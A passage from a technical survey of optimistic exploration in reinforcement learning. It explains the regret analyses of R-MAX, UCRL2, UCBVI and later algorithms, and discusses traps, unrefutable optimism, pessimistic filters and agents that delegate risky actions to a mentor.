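$$U^* \;\le\; \tilde U(\pi) \;\le\; U(\pi) + R_{\max}\cdot\Pr(\pi \text{ reaches an unknown pair within } T \text{ steps}).$$

The left inequality holds because no plan earns less in the model than in reality, and $\pi$ is the best plan in the model. The right inequality holds because a path that visits only known pairs has the same probability and the same reward in the model as in reality. The two averages can therefore differ only through paths that reach an unknown pair, and on those by at most $R_{\max}$.

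If the plan falls short of the best possible average by $\alpha$, it must therefore reach an unknown pair with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the agent averages at least one new observation in every ten such stretches of play. It needs at most $SAK_1$ of these observations in total, so it can't keep falling short. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this result the "implicit explore or exploit" lemma, because the agent does one or the other without knowing which.

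They proved it for games in which an opponent also influences the next state. The opponent may keep the agent away from unknown pairs, but play then stays among known pairs, where the model is right, so the agent earns the reward it planned for. An earlier algorithm, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's E³, explicitly decides at each point whether to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubted that it could be extended to such games, because the opponent may stop the agent from carrying out its choice.

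The estimates for known pairs are only approximately right. If every transition probability is within $\varepsilon/(STR_{\max})$ of the truth, the average reward of any plan over $T$ steps is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this by replacing the true probabilities with the estimated ones one step at a time and showing that each replacement changes the average by at most $\varepsilon/T$. To reach this accuracy, their proof sets $K_1$ to at least $(4STR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$. This is polynomial, but for two states, 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, it requires about four billion visits per pair.

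### UCRL2

R-MAX does not use its observations of a pair until it has made the required number of visits, and then it treats its estimate as exact. UCRL2, presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), uses the observations from the first visit on. It divides time into episodes and does the following in each one.

1. For every pair, it computes the average reward and the transition frequencies $\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)$ so far. The surviving models are the MDPs whose mean rewards lie within a confidence interval and whose transition probabilities $\tilde p$ satisfy
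$$\sum_{s'}\left|\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{14S\ln(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}},$$
where $t$ is the current step, $N(s,a)$ the number of earlier visits to the pair and $\delta$ the accepted risk of error.
2. It finds a surviving model and a policy that together give (almost) the highest long-run average reward.
3. It follows this policy until it has visited some pair as often within the episode as in all earlier episodes together.

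There are infinitely many surviving models, so the agent cannot compare them one by one. It uses extended value iteration, which treats the choice of model as part of the choice of action: in each state, the agent picks an action and also any transition probabilities that are still allowed. Let $u_i(s)$ be the most reward obtainable in $i$ steps from $s$ with this extra freedom, and $\tilde r(s,a)$ the highest surviving mean reward. Starting from $u_0 = 0$, the agent computes

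$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a\left\{\tilde r(s,a) + \max_{\tilde p}\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s')\,u_i(s')\right\}$$

until all states gain nearly the same amount per iteration. The inner maximum is easy to find. The agent adds half of the permitted deviation to the probability of the most valuable next state and takes the same amount away from the least valuable ones. In the example, suppose it estimates both the chance of climbing and the chance of falling at 0.1, with permitted deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. It raises the first to 0.2 and lowers the second to 0.05, so climbing promises 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

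The stopping rule keeps the number of plans small. In the two-state example, UCRL2 starts at most 83 episodes in a million steps. This matters because a plan may lose reward at first to gain more later. An agent that switched plans after every step could keep losing reward on climbs and leave before collecting the reward they lead to.

How much reward an agent can lose through a mistake depends on how long it needs to recover. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter $D$, the longest expected time to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. In the example $D$ is 10, since both the climb and the fall take ten steps on average. If the agent cannot reach some state from another, $D$ is infinite and the guarantee below is vacuous.

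### Tracing a broken promise along the path

Let $\tilde\rho$ be the average reward predicted by the optimistic model and $\rho^*$ the best average reward in the true process. If the true process is among the surviving models, then $\rho^*\le\tilde\rho$, so the regret per step is at most $\tilde\rho$ minus the average reward the agent obtains. UCRL2 finds the best model only approximately, which adds a small term to this bound.

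For simplicity, suppose the agent knows the rewards. Every state has a relative value $\tilde h(s)$ in the optimistic model, which records how much more the agent expects to collect in the long run by starting there than by starting elsewhere. If $a$ is the action the policy takes in $s$, then

$$\tilde\rho + \tilde h(s) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde h(s').$$

Now let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the state and action at step $t$. Rearranging, then adding and subtracting the true expected value of the next state, gives

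$$\tilde\rho - r(s_t,a_t) = \underbrace{\sum_{s'}(\tilde p-p)(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,\tilde h(s')}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,\tilde h(s')-\tilde h(s_{t+1})}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{\tilde h(s_{t+1})-\tilde h(s_t)}_{\text{change of position}}.$$

Luck averages out to zero, and the changes of position within an episode cancel except for the difference between its last state and its first. The rest of the sum is model error, and it includes only errors about the pairs on the path the agent took. Errors about other pairs add no regret, as with h3's error about arm C.

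In the two-state example with $p$ set at 0.4, the model predicts a reward of 0.8 per step. In High the agent earns 0.2 more than that, for ten steps on average, so being in High instead of Low is worth 2. The model overstates the chance of a successful climb by 0.3, so each attempt is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 less than predicted. In reality the agent spends half its time in Low, so it makes about 500 attempts over a thousand steps. The total shortfall is 300, which is exactly the difference between the 800 predicted and the 500 received. The agent's regret is only 100, because always staying would have earned 600.

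If the agent is losing much reward, its model must be badly wrong about pairs it is visiting, and every visit shrinks the set of values it still considers possible for that pair. In the example, climbing stops looking better than staying when the agent can rule out every $p$ above 0.15. If it is uncertain only about $p$, estimates it correctly at 0.1 and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error, it needs about 44,000 attempts to do this with UCRL2's intervals. Over those attempts, it would take about 88,000 steps and lose about 8,800 units of reward. It can take up to twice as long, because the agent reconsiders only when a count has doubled. A bettor who knew the true $p$ would multiply his capital by 100,000 in about 1,060 attempts by betting against the value 0.15, so most of the delay comes from intervals that are wider than necessary.

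To turn the decomposition into a bound, Jaksch and colleagues need a limit on the relative values. They show that no two states can differ by more than $D$. If they did, an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in $D$ steps on average and follow the better plan from there, losing at most $D$ units of reward on the way. (The model allows this journey because the agent may choose the true transition probabilities.) A step's model error is then at most $D$ times the confidence width of the pair, which is of order $\sqrt{S/N(s,a)}$. Adding $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ over all visits gives at most about $2.4\sqrt{SAT}$, where $T$ is now the total number of steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

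$$\text{Regret}(T) \le 34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

For the two-state example, this is less than the trivial bound of $T$ only after about 18 million steps.

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP, provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10 and that $D$ and $T$ are large enough. Their construction resembles the example. Every action moves the agent from a state with reward 0 to a state with reward 1 with the same small probability $q$, except for one action in one copy of the first state, whose probability is slightly larger, $q+e$. Since nearly every attempt fails, the agent needs about $q/e^2$ attempts per action to notice the difference, and meanwhile it loses about $e/4q$ per step. The rarer the transitions, the more reward the agent loses while gathering a given amount of evidence.

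The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, apart from constants and logarithms. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) narrows this gap by using confidence intervals that account for the variance of the transitions. For large $T$ its bound grows as $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair. In many processes $\Gamma$ is small, so little of the gap remains. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives the first algorithm for average reward that attains the best worst-case rate and also does better when outcomes vary little. Its lower bounds show that an agent without prior knowledge cannot achieve everything that an agent with prior knowledge can.

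### Problems that restart

In an episodic MDP, the agent returns to a starting state after every $H$ steps. A mistake can then cost at most $H$ units of reward, so the diameter no longer matters. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the algorithm UCBVI for this setting. It does not search through models. It plans with the observed transition frequencies $\hat p$ and adds a bonus to every pair it has rarely tried. Working backwards from the last step of the episode, where $\tilde V_{H+1}=0$, it computes

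$$\tilde Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{H,\; r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\tilde V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a)\right\},\qquad \tilde V_h(s)=\max_a\tilde Q_h(s,a),$$

and takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q_h$. In the simpler version, the bonus is $7HL/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. This is UCB's estimate plus bonus, carried back through the plan.

If the values $\tilde V$ are never too low, the loss in an episode is again at most the promise minus the value obtained, and

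$$\tilde V_1(s_1)-V_1^{\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[b_h(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{s'}(\hat p-p)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s')\right].$$

UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, improves on UCRL2's regret bound in two ways. UCRL2 allows for every possible error in a distribution over $S$ states, including the one that favours the most valuable states everywhere. UCBVI needs to allow only for error in the average value of the next state, which saves a factor of $\sqrt S$. Its second version also makes the bonus depend on how much that value varies. The variances contributed by the steps of an episode add up to the variance of its total reward, which is at most $H^2$ because the total lies between 0 and $H$. Bounding the variance of each step by $H^2$ separately would give a total of $H^3$, so the tighter bound saves a factor of $\sqrt H$. With ten states and ten steps per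 episode, each improvement cuts the leading term of the regret bound by a factor of about 3.2.

Over $K$ episodes, UCBVI's regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ once $K$ is large enough, and this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities can differ from one step of the episode to the next, the agent has $H$ times as many pairs to learn about, and the lower bound becomes $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. Most of the recent work concerns this harder case.

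| Algorithm | Regret for large $K$, without constants | Optimal, up to logarithms, from |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,\log K$ | about $S^3AH^3$ episodes |
| Modified MVP | $\sqrt{H^3SAK\log^5 K}$ | the first episode |
| MORE-UCBVI | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | sufficiently large $K$ |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap for short runs with a modified version of MVP, another optimistic algorithm that plans with an estimated model. For ten states, four actions and ten steps, UCBVI's guarantee reaches the optimal order only after about four million episodes, while theirs has it for any number of episodes. However, their bound contains the fifth power of a logarithm. With a 5 per cent risk of error, the bound stays above the trivial bound $HK$ for the first 14 billion episodes, even if its unspecified constant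 is 1.

Experiments by Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, show the same weakness. For problems of the size they tested, a bound's constants matter more than its order. On random MDPs with three states and three actions, MVP's regret began to level off only after a million episodes, while the variance-based version of UCBVI did far better. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must swim against a current to reach a reward, MVP's regret did not level off. Drago and colleagues also tightened UCBVI's bonuses, changing nothing else in the algorithm, and cut its regret on RiverSwim by almost half.

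The last logarithm fell in October 2026, when Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, presented MORE-UCBVI. Ordinary bonuses contain a factor of about $\sqrt{\log K}$ because they must keep every estimate above the truth in every episode, and the agent pays for this factor on each visit. In MORE-UCBVI the logarithm shrinks as visits accumulate. Its estimates may therefore fall below the true values, and the agent is no longer strictly optimistic. The regret then splits into two parts, as

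$$V^*-V^\pi = (V^*-\tilde V)+(\tilde V-V^\pi),$$

and Zamir and colleagues prove that the first part stays small enough in total. The either-or argument thus tolerates a promise that is slightly too low, as long as the shortfalls add up to less than the bonuses save.

Other recent results change the problem or the method. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode and that an episode's total reward is at most 1. The benchmark is then $\sqrt{SAK}$, the rate for a contextual bandit with $S$ possible situations, so in the long run planning over many steps need not increase regret. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent can do without optimism, because for every prior, the average regret of posterior sampling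 under that prior has the optimal order in $K$, up to logarithmic factors.

### When there are too many states to count

All these algorithms keep a count for each state-action pair, which is useless if the agent almost never sees the same state twice. The agent then needs hypotheses that generalise across states, such as linear functions or neural networks.

*Optimistic MLE* (2022), by Qinghua Liu and colleagues, analyses optimistic maximum likelihood, in which each hypothesis is a whole model. After each episode, the agent retains every model whose log-likelihood on all the data is within $\beta$ of the highest. It then picks the retained model that predicts the highest expected return and follows that model's best policy. This is Sunehag and Hutter's likelihood-ratio rule with the threshold $z = e^{-\beta}$. If the reward at each of an episode's $H$ steps lies between 0 and 1, and the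 policy's true expected return is $\Delta$ below the prediction, then the model's probability for some set of possible episodes is wrong by at least $\Delta/H$, so data from that policy are evidence against the model. Liu and colleagues prove that the agent needs only polynomially many episodes in a wide range of problems, including many where it cannot observe the state directly.

GOLF, from *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) by Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu and Sobhan Miryoosefi, has no model of the transitions. Its hypotheses are functions $f_h(s,a)$ that predict the total reward still to come. Such a function makes a testable claim at every step, namely that $f_h(s,a)$ equals the expected reward plus the highest value of $f_{h+1}$ in the next state. If $\pi$ is the policy that always takes the action with the highest predicted value, the broken promise is once more a sum of errors along the path:

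$$\max_a f_1(s_1,a)-V_1^\pi(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[f_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\right].$$

GOLF keeps the functions whose squared error on past data is close to that of the best fit, and acts on the one that predicts the highest value at the start. Random transitions give even a correct function some squared error, so the agent has to separate this noise from real mistakes. The proof requires the class to contain the correct one-step prediction for each of its members, a strong condition that adding functions to the class can break. Under this condition, the regret grows as $\sqrt K$, with a factor that depends on a version of the eluder dimension that counts how often a new policy can expose errors that earlier policies did not.

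Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has become central to fine-tuning language models, but that complete statistical results exist only for relatively basic settings. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), Tengyang Xie and colleagues add an optimistic bonus, similar in spirit to Kumar and Becker's, to a standard method of training a language model on comparisons between answers. They prove that the model can become nearly optimal even if it rarely produces good answers at the start. In a preliminary experiment, their method needed fewer comparisons than versions without the bonus. But in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi prove that algorithms that search by sampling from the starting model must run longer the rarer that model's good answers are, even when little feedback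 would be enough.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), by Jens Tuyls and colleagues, tests a bonus much like the one for linear bandits, using the model's internal activations as the features of an answer. Answers whose features differ more from those of earlier answers receive a larger bonus. On problems from a mathematics competition, a model trained with the bonus needed about a third as many attempts as one trained without it to reach the same success rate. The linear-bandit guarantee does not apply here, because an answer's correctness need not be a linear function of the activations.

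## Promises that cannot be refuted and mistakes that cannot be undone

UCRL2's regret bound grows with the diameter, which is infinite when the agent cannot get from some state to another, so the bound then guarantees nothing. An optimistic agent may try forever to reach a state it cannot reach, or enter a state it can never leave. The argument that an optimistic hypothesis is either rewarded or refuted assumes that the agent can refute a false hypothesis and that testing it won't ruin the agent's chances of later reward.

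### A state the agent can never reach

Ortner (2008), in *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable*, describes a process with two states and an agent that judges policies by their long-run average reward. The agent starts in the first state, where neither of its two actions ever leads to the second, but it doesn't know this. It has never seen the second state, so its most optimistic hypothesis is that the second state gives the maximum reward and that the agent could stay there forever.

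Suppose that in the example, staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while trying gives 0 and might lead to the second state, which would give 1 per step forever. The agent is unsure only about $p$, the probability that a try succeeds, and its true value is 0. If $p$ were a half, the agent would need two tries on average, and if $p$ were one in a million, it would need a million. The long-run average reward is 1 in both cases, because a finite delay does not change an average over an infinite future. In the earlier example with the states Low and High, climbing became less attractive as $p$ fell, because the agent kept falling back and had to climb again. Here a single success is enough, so the promised average is 1 for every positive $p$.

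The agent can refute any positive value of $p$. A bettor who bets that $p$ is 0 multiplies his capital by $1/(1-p)$ after each failure, so he reaches 100 after about $4.6/p$ failures, which is about 460 for $p = 0.01$ and 4.6 million for one in a million. But however many failures the agent has seen, some smaller values remain unrefuted, and they still imply a payoff of 1. The agent therefore keeps trying forever and loses 0.5 a step.

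Ortner compares this with chess programs that evaluate a completely blocked position by counting pieces. They score the side with more pieces as ahead, while a human player sees at once that the game is a draw because neither side can break through.

Ortner explains the failure with the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of refutability. Popper used refutability to separate empirical hypotheses from metaphysical ones, and thought it guaranteed scientific progress towards the truth. To claim that an event has positive probability is, in effect, to claim that it will occur somewhere in an infinite series of trials, and no finite series can contradict that. Ortner argues that optimism works when it is refutable, because an agent whose hypothesis survives is then doing well. In the two-state example, the hypothesis survives even though the agent is doing badly.

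Popper accepted a cut-off beyond which an improbable statistical hypothesis counts as refuted. But transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so no single cut-off works for every process. As Ortner puts it, "giving up optimism may always happen one step too early". An agent that stops after a thousand failures, for example, might have succeeded on the next try.

In a footnote, Ortner extends the criticism to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss. He isn't sure that a Markov decision process is the right model of the wager. Still, the wager assumes a positive probability of reaching heaven, which no experience could refute. In both cases, an eternal reward also makes the size of the probability irrelevant.

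Letting the agent consider only states it has already visited is not enough, as Ortner's second example shows. The process is the same, but the agent starts in the second state, where both actions lead to the first state with certainty. The second state is transient, which means that the agent leaves it for good whatever it does. The agent tries only one of the two actions before leaving. For all it knows, the other action gives the maximum reward and would have let it stay, so it keeps trying to get back.

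### How long a discounting agent keeps trying

An agent that discounts future rewards does eventually stop, because delay now has a cost. Let $V$ be the value of trying until a try succeeds. A try pays nothing now. On the next step the agent is either in the second state, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or back where it was:

$$V = \gamma\left[\frac{p}{1-\gamma} + (1-p)V\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}.$$

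Staying is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Trying is therefore better only if the last fraction exceeds a half, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is about 0.0101. After $n$ failures and no success, the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is about $3/n$, because $(1-3/n)^n$ is about 0.05. About 300 failures therefore bring the bound below the threshold. The agent has then refuted every value of $p$ that would make trying worthwhile, though not the claim that $p$ is positive. Ortner suggests a comparison of this kind as a stopping rule. The number of failures needed is about 3,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 30,000 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

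This repair helps little because it comes after most of the value is lost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying from the start is worth 50. An agent that first fails 300 times can collect only $50 \times 0.99^{300}$, or about 2.5, so it has lost 95 per cent of the value. A more patient agent loses the same share because, at the threshold, $1-p$ is almost equal to $\gamma$. The failures that reduce the probability of the record to 5 per cent therefore also reduce the weight of future rewards to about 5 per cent.

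### What the other repairs assume

R-MAX avoids the problem by requiring as input how long the best policy takes to bring its average reward close to the long-run value. Ortner points out that this number can also be used to tell how small the relevant transition probabilities can be. A known diameter would help in the same way. If the agent knows that every possible journey takes at most 100 steps on average, then $p$ is either 0 or at least 0.01, and about 300 failures rule out a $p$ of 0.01 or more.

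UCRL2 needs no such number, but it assumes that the process is communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. If so, an agent that keeps trying to reach a state eventually succeeds. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) shows that designers often break this assumption by accident. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the states are all combinations of a car's position and speed. Some of these are unreachable, such as a car at the left-hand edge that is already moving right, because it would have needed a run-up from beyond the edge. In a simulated taxi problem, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable, and UCRL's regret grew in proportion to time.

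Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari's algorithm REGAL uses a limit on the span, the largest difference in relative value between two states under the best policy. In the two-state example, the second state is worth $1/p$ more than the first, because an agent in the first state loses 1 unit per step for $1/p$ steps on average. An agent that knows the span is at most 100 can therefore discard every positive $p$ below 0.01 before it acts. The span is never larger than the diameter and can be finite when the diameter is infinite. But if $p$ is really 0.0001, a limit of 100 is too low, and the agent will probably give up after 300 failures and miss the better state. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a version that doesn't need the limit, but Fruit and colleagues report a major flaw in its proof.

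Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, truncates optimism instead. If the agent has taken an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/SA}$ times by step $t$, the algorithm treats transitions from that state and action to any unvisited state as impossible. With two states and two actions, the limit is about 50 tries at step 10,000 and 500 at step one million. Because the limit keeps rising, the agent occasionally tries again, but these tries take up a vanishing share of its time. TUCRL's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, and depends on the diameter of only the part of the process where the agent can get from any state to any other. The guarantee requires the agent to start in that part, so it doesn't cover Ortner's second example.

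Fruit and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge, an agent can achieve the logarithmic regret possible in bandits with a fixed gap only by taking unacceptably long to learn in some cases. They use a family of processes much like the two-state example. If the second state is unreachable, logarithmic regret allows only about $\ln T$ tries in $T$ steps. If $p$ is in fact 0.01, the agent needs about 100 tries, which would take $e^{100}$ steps, a number with 44 digits. An agent that makes $\sqrt{T}$ tries needs about 10,000 steps.

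Later, *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) presented the first computationally tractable algorithm that attains the optimal rate, $\sqrt{\text{span}\cdot SAT}$ up to logarithms, without knowing the span. However, with two states, two actions and a span of 2, its bound reaches that rate only after about $10^{21}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same calculation, the algorithm FOCUS from *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* needs 64 steps.

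FOCUS limits how much more valuable any state can be than the worst state, and this limit grows with the square root of the horizon. For two states, two actions and a million steps, the limit is 250. A try earns 0.5 less reward than staying, so it is worthwhile only if $250p$ exceeds 0.5, and the agent can ignore any $p$ below about 0.002. The guarantee holds for weakly communicating processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other apart from transient ones, so it also covers Ortner's second example. The part of the regret that dominates early on must still grow with the square of the span if the agent doesn't know the span, but it can grow linearly if the agent does.

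A simulator would not remove the difficulty either. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, consider a learner that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, with the number of samples fixed in advance. In the worst case, the learner needs a number of samples proportional to the diameter. Their method achieves this without knowing the diameter, but the corresponding result for the span requires a discount factor tuned to the span.

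### Heaven and hell

In all these examples the agent wastes time but can still go back to the better action, whereas in Hutter's heaven-and-hell example it cannot. The agent must choose between two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0 at every later step. In the other world, the doors are swapped. The agent cannot find out which world it is in before it chooses.

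Suppose a policy chooses the left door with probability $q$. Over $T$ later steps, its expected regret is $(1-q)T$ in the first world and $qT$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so any policy has expected regret of at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds, and a coin toss achieves exactly $T/2$ in both. This pair of worlds is not learnable in the sense of *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, because no family of policies makes the regret, as a share of the total reward at stake, go to zero in both worlds as the discount factor approaches 1.

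There are two hypotheses, both deterministic, and one of them is true. Under either one, the agent can earn a reward of 1 per step, so an optimistic agent chooses between them by its tie-breaking rule. If it chooses the false one, the first reward of 0 refutes that hypothesis, and the agent then knows for certain that it should have taken the other door. It can't use this knowledge because it can't go back, so it fails even though it learns quickly and there is no noise.

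*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the horizon, and Hell meets this definition.

An agent that has gone through the wrong door still satisfies Sunehag and Hutter's optimality theorem, because the theorem compares its performance only with what is achievable from there. A designer who counts only errors may therefore reward an agent for destroying itself.

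The same happens with $\gamma$-regret, the other measure for which FOCUS has a guarantee. It compares the reward at each step with the best discounted value the agent could get from its current state. An agent that takes the wrong door has a $\gamma$-regret of at most 1, all from the choice itself, while its ordinary regret is about $T$. Because the comparison always starts from the agent's current state, low $\gamma$-regret is achievable without any assumption about which states the agent can reach.

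### Agents that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result about agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position with probability 1. If the true environment doesn't give such an agent near-maximal reward forever, then for any event, it is certain that either the event happens or the agent at some point loses the ability to bring it about.

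Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction. The agent then ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Incapacitation in this sense severely restricts a capable agent in the real world.

The proof relies on a promise like the one in Ortner's example. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the edge of a cliff and never jumps. Some computable environment matches the true one except that the first jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations are the same in both, so it never jumps in that environment either. It passes up the maximum reward every time it stands at the edge, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. If the agent jumps five times and then stops, the same argument applies to an environment in which the sixth jump brings the reward. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try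 every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and it cannot survive infinitely many.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful.

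The theorem doesn't apply to an optimistic agent with a finite list of hypotheses, because the agent eventually runs out of promises to test. Even so, one of those tests can be enough to ruin the agent.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that it can be reasonable to give up asymptotic optimality, and illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action giving 0 forever and divides the rest among the possible steps, with less for later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the action gives 0 forever is about 0.99 and another try is worth at most 0.455,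 so the agent chooses the first action. An optimist would never stop trying the second action, just as it never gave up on the arm whose high rewards were always due to start in the next round.

### Ruling out disaster first

Sunehag and Hutter propose a pessimistic filter. The agent rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. Their error bounds apply to the remaining actions, but the filter may have removed the best one.

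In the heaven-and-hell example, the filter removes both doors, so the agent has to consider them again. If there is also a hallway that gives a reward of 0.5 per step in both worlds, the filter leaves only the hallway, and the agent stays there. Its regret is $T/2$ in each world, the same as the expected regret of choosing a door by coin toss, but it has no chance of ending up in hell. The filter also depends on how many environments the agent considers possible. In a rich enough class, every action is disastrous in some environment, so the filter removes them all.

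Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give conditions under which caution of this kind leads to low regret. On each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily low. They assume that the policy does well on the most familiar input and that its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. Their algorithm is pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs and abstains on all those beyond a certain distance from the most familiar one. This distance is larger when the total number of rounds is larger. The algorithm is optimistic about closer inputs and commits unless the evidence already shows that committing is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its regret per round goes to 0 as the total number of rounds grows.

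They also show that caution is necessary but has limits. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the expected distance to be infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every input lies at a distance equal to the horizon $T$, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. A single commitment might lose an amount proportional to $T$, and never committing might forgo 1 in each of $T$ rounds, so the agent faces the same problem as with the two doors.

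### Delegating to an advisor

The agent can avoid choosing between the doors itself if an advisor chooses first. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any action over to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking an optimal action. It can otherwise perform badly. For example, in an ordinary bandit, where no arm is a trap, an advisor that pulls arms at random meets both conditions.

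Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent draws a hypothesis by posterior sampling and finds the best action under it. It takes that action itself only if every hypothesis not yet ruled out gives the advisor some chance of taking it, which shows that the action is safe. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. If rewards matter for about $1/\alpha$ steps, where $\alpha = 1-\gamma$, the total regret is at most of order $\alpha^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $\alpha^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 steps, that is 1,000 units of regret and 10 delegations, ignoring constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. The result covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

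Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, works in any computable environment. It explores only by letting a mentor act, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking the mentor to act. Its safety while exploring depends entirely on the mentor, whom the designer must trust not to cause the disaster in question.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends regret guarantees to infinitely many states. The agent asks for help when it has not seen the mentor take its intended action in any state close enough to the current one. The number of questions and the regret, measured against the mentor, both grow only slightly more slowly than the horizon $T$. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the rate is roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten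 numbers and a million steps, that is about 530,000, ignoring constants. The agent must also be able to measure the distance between any two states exactly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has yet built such a detector.

### Worlds where mistakes are repairable

Most of the theory of optimism excludes traps. Episodic problems reset the agent, and bandits keep the expected loss from every pull bounded. Sunehag and Hutter mention "safe" environments, meaning that the best achievable value is the same after every history that can occur. Assuming that a process is communicating solves both problems of this section, because the agent can reach every state that a hypothesis makes predictions about and can recover from every mistake. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that communicating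 processes with finitely many states are learnable even when the agent can't observe the state directly.

Cohen and colleagues object that assuming that no mistake is fatal is a dangerous simplification. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse with another kind, but an algorithm designed for a world without fatal mistakes may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its design ignores them.

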